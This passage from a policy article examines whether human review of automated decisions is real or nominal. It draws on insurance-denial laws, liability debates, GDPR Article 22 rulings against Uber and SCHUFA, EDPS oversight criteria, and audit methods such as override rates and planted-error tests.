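Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, comes closer to banning batch denials. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement, but it doesn't set a minimum review time either.

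State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans (the private Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case) and health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal rules that took effect in 2024 require a suitably qualified professional to review medical denials in Medicare Advantage. The Medicare agency has also told insurers that they can't end nursing care based only on a predicted length of stay. Like SB 1120, these rules address who decides and on what basis.

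There is a reasonable case against a legal minimum review time, because a reviewer could leave an easy file open until the time ran out, and a difficult one might need far longer. It would probably be more useful to stop insurers from scoring reviewers on speed and to make insurers justify their staffing.

### The moral crumple zone

When a nominal review fails, the reviewer's name is on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper on accidents in automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of a technology they barely controlled.

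One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in a confusing situation that automation had left them little chance to practice for. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes rather than on how the system had contributed to them.

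The Polish clerks fit this description well, since they were formally responsible for profiles that they felt unable to change. Cigna's medical directors fit it less well. The lawsuit is against the company, not the individual doctors, and a reviewer who lacks real control can still share the blame for pretending to have it. The directors are doctors, and anyone who signs thousands of denials a day must know that they haven't read the files.

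### Who should answer for a bad result

Vaidya reports that provider groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices. The American Medical Association (AMA) similarly holds, as policy, that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment should accept liability for harm caused directly by a system failure or misdiagnosis, and should carry insurance for it. The AMA also wants the FDA to base its oversight of generative AI on risk.

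The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has proposed that the FDA count a human reviewer when rating a product's risk. Device makers would benefit twice if the FDA accepted, because having a reviewer could lower the rating before the sale, and the reviewer could then take the blame if the product failed.

However, the FDA can't do everything the provider groups might mean by "responsible". It can require manufacturers to provide evidence, warnings and monitoring, but courts and legislatures decide who compensates an injured patient. Stricter FDA review can even protect manufacturers from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, blocks many claims for damages under state law. Makers of devices with ordinary 510(k) clearance generally don't get that protection.

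EU law is more favourable to patients on this point. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. If defective software injures a patient, the manufacturer has to pay even if a doctor's mistake contributed, although it may be able to recover some of the money from others. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and certain damage to property and data, so it wouldn't help a job applicant whom a recruiter wrongly rejected.

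The best argument for keeping clinicians liable is that it gives them a reason to pay attention. If developers always bore the liability, a tired doctor would have one less reason to check the patient's record. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a milder form of accountability in a flight-simulation experiment in 2000. People who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than other participants.

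But those participants had instruments they could use to check the automated advice. Accountability can't have the same effect on a reviewer who has no file to read. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the AI. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to take AI warnings seriously, but also to agree with false ones.

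When developers and doctors argue over who is responsible for an error, they also leave out the employer, who decides that one person will review 300 cases a day. A developer should answer for an error that better testing would have found, and a doctor for one that was visible in a file they had time to read. If the doctor had 96 seconds and needed five minutes, more of the responsibility should fall on whoever set the schedule. The AMA's policy on mandated tools comes closest to assigning responsibility this way, but it covers only organisations that require doctors to use an AI system. A hospital can make the system optional and still set a workload that nobody could manage without it.

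## How a court or regulator can tell real review from a formality

European courts have had to decide whether a human review was real in cases under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

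### What counts as a human decision under Article 22

Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve whatever the software decides. The reviewer's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, likewise treats a decision without meaningful human intervention as solely automated.

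In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side, and Uber did not show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted between temporarily blocking them and deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court found that the decisions were solely automated, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati.

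A lower court had reached the opposite conclusion in March 2021, accepting that Uber's staff had played a real part. Both courts considered the same team in Kraków, but the appeal court expected Uber to prove what the team had done.

A reviewer doesn't always have to telephone the person affected, since an investigator might be able to establish fraud from trip records alone. But Uber could have supported its account with ordinary evidence, such as investigators' notes or the number of flagged drivers they had cleared. The court also refused to let the company cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

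On the same day, the court also treated Uber's ride allocation, pricing and driver ratings as automated decisions, along with a "fraud probability score" used by its competitor Ola. Nobody claimed that a person reviewed each ride allocation, so an important question was whether the effects on drivers were significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

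The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, the credit agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

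Uber lost because it couldn't show what its reviewers had done, whereas the SCHUFA case depended on how much the score influenced the bank. A loan officer might have full authority and read every application, yet refuse nearly everyone with a poor score. How often people follow the software can therefore be evidence, although the court in SCHUFA set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A rejected applicant could use that judgment against the retailer whose recruiter invited the CV tool's top twenty candidates every time for a year.

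### Whether the law has changed

Article 22 of the GDPR still has its original wording. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, in a different part of the Digital Omnibus from the one that amended the AI Act. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. A business paper published by SP ČR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, calls the change a "necessary step towards greater coherence with the AI Act".

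The member states have resisted the change of structure. In April 2026, the presidency of the Council, where their governments negotiate, proposed a compromise that kept the prohibition and its "rights-based nature", according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But the compromise makes the contract exception easier to use. Under the May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

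That change could reduce the number of sham reviewers, since a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person made it. It would also mean that more people get a human review only if they ask for one. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too.

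### Turning four conditions into evidence

A reviewer can satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR and still do harm. If a doctor considers every file carefully but changes more right answers than wrong ones, the decisions are still not solely automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a more demanding definition in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Oversight is effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

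The EDPS bases its criteria on four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, by Sterz, Baum and colleagues. In that paper, oversight is effective "if and only if" the person meets all four, so an investigator needs to find only one missing to show that oversight was ineffective. In ProPublica's account of Cigna, the doctors had no patient file open, so their motives and workload would hardly matter. Showing that oversight works is harder because it requires evidence on every condition, and the knowledge and power a person needs vary with the setting.

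The EDPS paper describes failures that illustrate each condition.

| Condition | What an investigator could examine | Failure described by the EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether the reviewer can change the result, and who has to agree | An advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
| Epistemic access | Which records the reviewer opened, and how well they do the task unaided | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when simple explanations accompanied wrong recommendations |
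| Self-control | Workload, length of shifts and distractions | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Fitting intentions | Targets, pay and disciplinary records | Australian officials sent out automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control is that a person can carry out their own intentions, which a seizure could prevent. The EDPS changes this slightly to "agency", meaning that the reviewer can override the system when appropriate, and says that reviewers can't exercise it if they fear consequences from their employer. This version is more useful to an authority because a manager's emails are easier to examine than a reviewer's state of mind.

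Intentions are the hardest condition to prove. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. An investigator can at least find out whether the employer rewards people for agreeing with the software.

On the burden of proof, the EDPS also suggests that an organisation whose reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is deciding by itself and provide oversight accordingly. It adds a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who co-wrote an analysis of the AI Act's clause on automation bias, to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers may fail. Under this proposal, organisations would have to disclose whether their oversight is genuine or symbolic and publish test results.

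### What the draft European standard covers

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may give authorities a more specific list for the AI Act. Germany's standards body published it in August for public comment. The contents page in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows what providers would have to deal with:

- the situations in which a person may need to intervene, and how quickly;
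- what happens when intervention in real time is technically infeasible, or when the overseer has too much to do;
- the conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer, and limits on the risk that remains;
- separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state;
- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it.

The clause on testing may be the most important, because Article 14 of the Act mentions only awareness of automation bias. If the final standard requires providers to test for the bias, a company that wants the presumption of compliance could not rely on a warning banner alone. But the clause's value will depend on what counts as a test. A questionnaire asking staff whether they know about the bias would be much weaker than a trial that includes wrong outputs.

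For remote biometric identification, the draft covers "manual reviewer independence mechanisms" and a technical barrier against unreviewed outputs. This could fill a gap in Article 14, which doesn't specify how to stop the second verifier from copying the first.

DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would therefore help an authority judge the maker of the CV tool, but it would help much less in judging whether the retailer gave its recruiter enough time.

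### Override rates and time per case

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but it is also one of the easiest to misread because it doesn't show whether the reviewer overrode the right cases. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A careful reviewer overrides exactly those 50, leaving no errors. A careless reviewer who overrides 50 cases at random corrects two or three errors on average and spoils 47 or 48 correct outputs, leaving about 95 errors. Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%.

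The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this could reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement, so the figure alone can't show whether their review was real.

An authority can learn more from the override rate if it knows from another source how often the system errs. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override only 1%, they catch at most one error in five. A rate that falls steadily while the system stays the same is also worth investigating. A high rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because reviewers may be compensating for a bad system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary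 guide for EU institutions, advises against using a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly.

Time per case is better evidence of a sham review than of a real one. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who spent five minutes on a case, according to the record, may have just left the file open while answering emails. Logs of which documents the reviewer opened are somewhat better evidence, although people can open a document without reading it.

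The right amount of time also depends on the task. In an example from the EDPS, judging whether a photograph shows a driving offence takes longer than checking whether it shows someone driving. An employer could set a benchmark by timing experienced staff as they decide a sample of cases without the software. If they need five minutes per case and the employer allows reviewers 96 seconds, the employer would have to explain how the software makes a proper check so much quicker.

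### Deciding before the software answers

A more informative method is to have the reviewer record a decision before seeing the software's output. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent. The employer can then compare the reviewer's first answer, the software's answer and the final decision to see how often seeing the output changed the reviewer's decision.

Suppose a reviewer and the software initially disagree in 80 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer switches to the software's answer in 78 of them. This could be deference, or it could be good judgement if the software was right in all 78, so someone still has to find out the correct answers. Reviewers may also enter a careless first answer if they expect the software to correct it.

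It would be slow for reviewers to decide every case before seeing the tool's output. An employer could require this for only a random 5% of cases, which would be 15 a day for a reviewer who handles 300. That would also show whether the reviewer can still do the task unaided. This works poorly for some tasks. A recruiter can't rank 400 CVs before looking at the tool's ranking, but could assess twenty chosen at random. A nurse may not have been thinking about sepsis before a sepsis alarm goes off, so there may be no earlier decision to record.

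### Outcome audits

An outcome audit compares finished decisions with better evidence or an expert's judgement. The EDPS's checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sample, and recommends including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An insurer that audited only its approvals, for instance, would miss wrongful denials.

Audits measure whether the final decision was right, which matters most, but the correct answer is often unavailable. A bank can see whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, a retailer can't learn how the job applicants it rejected would have performed. An expert who re-examines such cases may be influenced by the original decision unless the auditor hides it.

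The EDPS warns that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. It recommends checking more of the risky cases and including different groups of people in the sample. A random sample also has to be large when errors are rare. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, an auditor has to check about 5,000 decisions to find 50 in which the reviewer had an error to catch.

### Planting errors

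An employer can avoid that long search by planting errors whose correct answers it already knows. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the detection rate is 80%. Because 50 cases are only a sample, the true rate could be higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of planted errors *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

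If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors (*p* = 0.8, *n* = 50), the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 0.78 ± 0.11, or roughly 67% to 89%. If an authority required reviewers to catch at least 75% of errors, the test could not show whether this reviewer met the requirement. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take around 250 planted errors.

The test also needs to include correct outputs, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly rejects them. If the same reviewer wrongly rejected 4% of correct outputs, then in 1,000 real cases with 50 errors, they would correct 40 of the errors but introduce 38 new ones.

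Tests with planted errors can overstate reviewers' performance in other ways. The employer may choose mistakes that are easier to spot than the software's real ones. People also become less vigilant when failures are rare, so a test in which half the outputs are wrong will probably overstate how well they do at work. If only 2% of cases contain planted errors, a test with 50 errors needs 2,500 cases, which is more than eight days' work for a reviewer who handles 300 a day. Spreading the errors among ten reviewers could produce a result sooner, but the average might hide one person who catches almost nothing.

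Planted cases take longer to prepare than to review. At 96 seconds each, a reviewer can finish 50 in 80 minutes. But someone has to invent errors that are plausible and definitely wrong, and if a specialist needs half an hour for each case, preparing 50 takes 25 hours. A large insurer could easily pay for this work. Small clinics could share a set, though they would need to replace the cases before staff began to recognise them.

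### Is it safe to plant errors in live work?

Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and then shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this approach for keeping overseers attentive. The method is fairly safe because the weapons exist only in the images and the software reveals them immediately.

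AESIA limits its "forced error" mode to test environments because an error such as a wrong insulin dose would be far more dangerous in a real patient's record. The EDPS's checklist is a little more permissive. It recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only when this won't affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance.

Under that condition, an insurer could put fictional claims in a doctor's queue and stop the system from sending out the decisions. An employer could do the same with invented CVs if it removed them before choosing whom to interview. A hospital could use fictional patients for a routine task, but in an emergency department even a fictional alert could take a nurse away from someone who needs help. A simulation outside working hours would be safer there, although staff would know it was a test. In live tests, a reviewer might also mistake a real error for a planted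 one and treat it less seriously.

A high detection rate doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a particular case. If Uber had shown that its Kraków team caught 80% of planted errors, a deactivated driver could still have asked what the team did about their account. To answer, Uber would have needed a record of the evidence the reviewer considered and the reasons for the decision. A regulator checking a whole system would learn more from the detection rate than from a record of one case.

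### What the three kinds of rule require

The EDPS's checklist includes nearly all of these measures, along with a maximum workload for each shift and the authority to stop the system without fear of reprisal. But the EDPS says the checklist is for self-assessment, not formal compliance, and the binding rules require much less.

| Measure | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | US device law | Professional codes |
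|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Deployers must keep logs but don't have to calculate a rate | Not required | Not required |
| Time per case | No minimum, though too little time could mean inadequate "support" | The FDA considers whether users would have time to review, but doesn't measure it in hospitals | No minimum |
| Decision before the output | Permitted | Permitted; makers of detection aids often compare readings with and without the software | Permitted |
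| Outcome audit | Providers and deployers must monitor the system, but not specifically the reviewer's accuracy | Makers and hospitals must report certain serious harm; no general audit of reviewers | ABA Opinion 512 accepts testing a tool on a sample, but there is no general duty to audit reviewers |
| Planted errors | Permitted, and AESIA recommends them in test environments | Permitted in makers' studies, but not a general requirement | Not required |

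The FDA comes closest to requiring evidence of how people perform with a device, because it can ask for reader studies and human-factors tests before the device goes on sale. But those tests use the maker's participants rather than the hospital's own staff, and the FDA doesn't routinely require them for non-device clinical decision support. The professional codes focus mainly on individual cases, so a medical board could ask a doctor to justify one prescription without finding out how many of the software's errors that doctor usually misses.

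The AI Act gives authorities more evidence, since they can examine a provider's documents and a deployer's logs. However, Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight.

Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR may be more useful to an applicant whom the retailer's tool ranked too low for an interview. The applicant could already argue that the rejection was solely automated. If the court followed the Amsterdam ruling, the retailer would need evidence of what its recruiter did, and a year of invitations that matched the tool's list would be weak evidence of real review.
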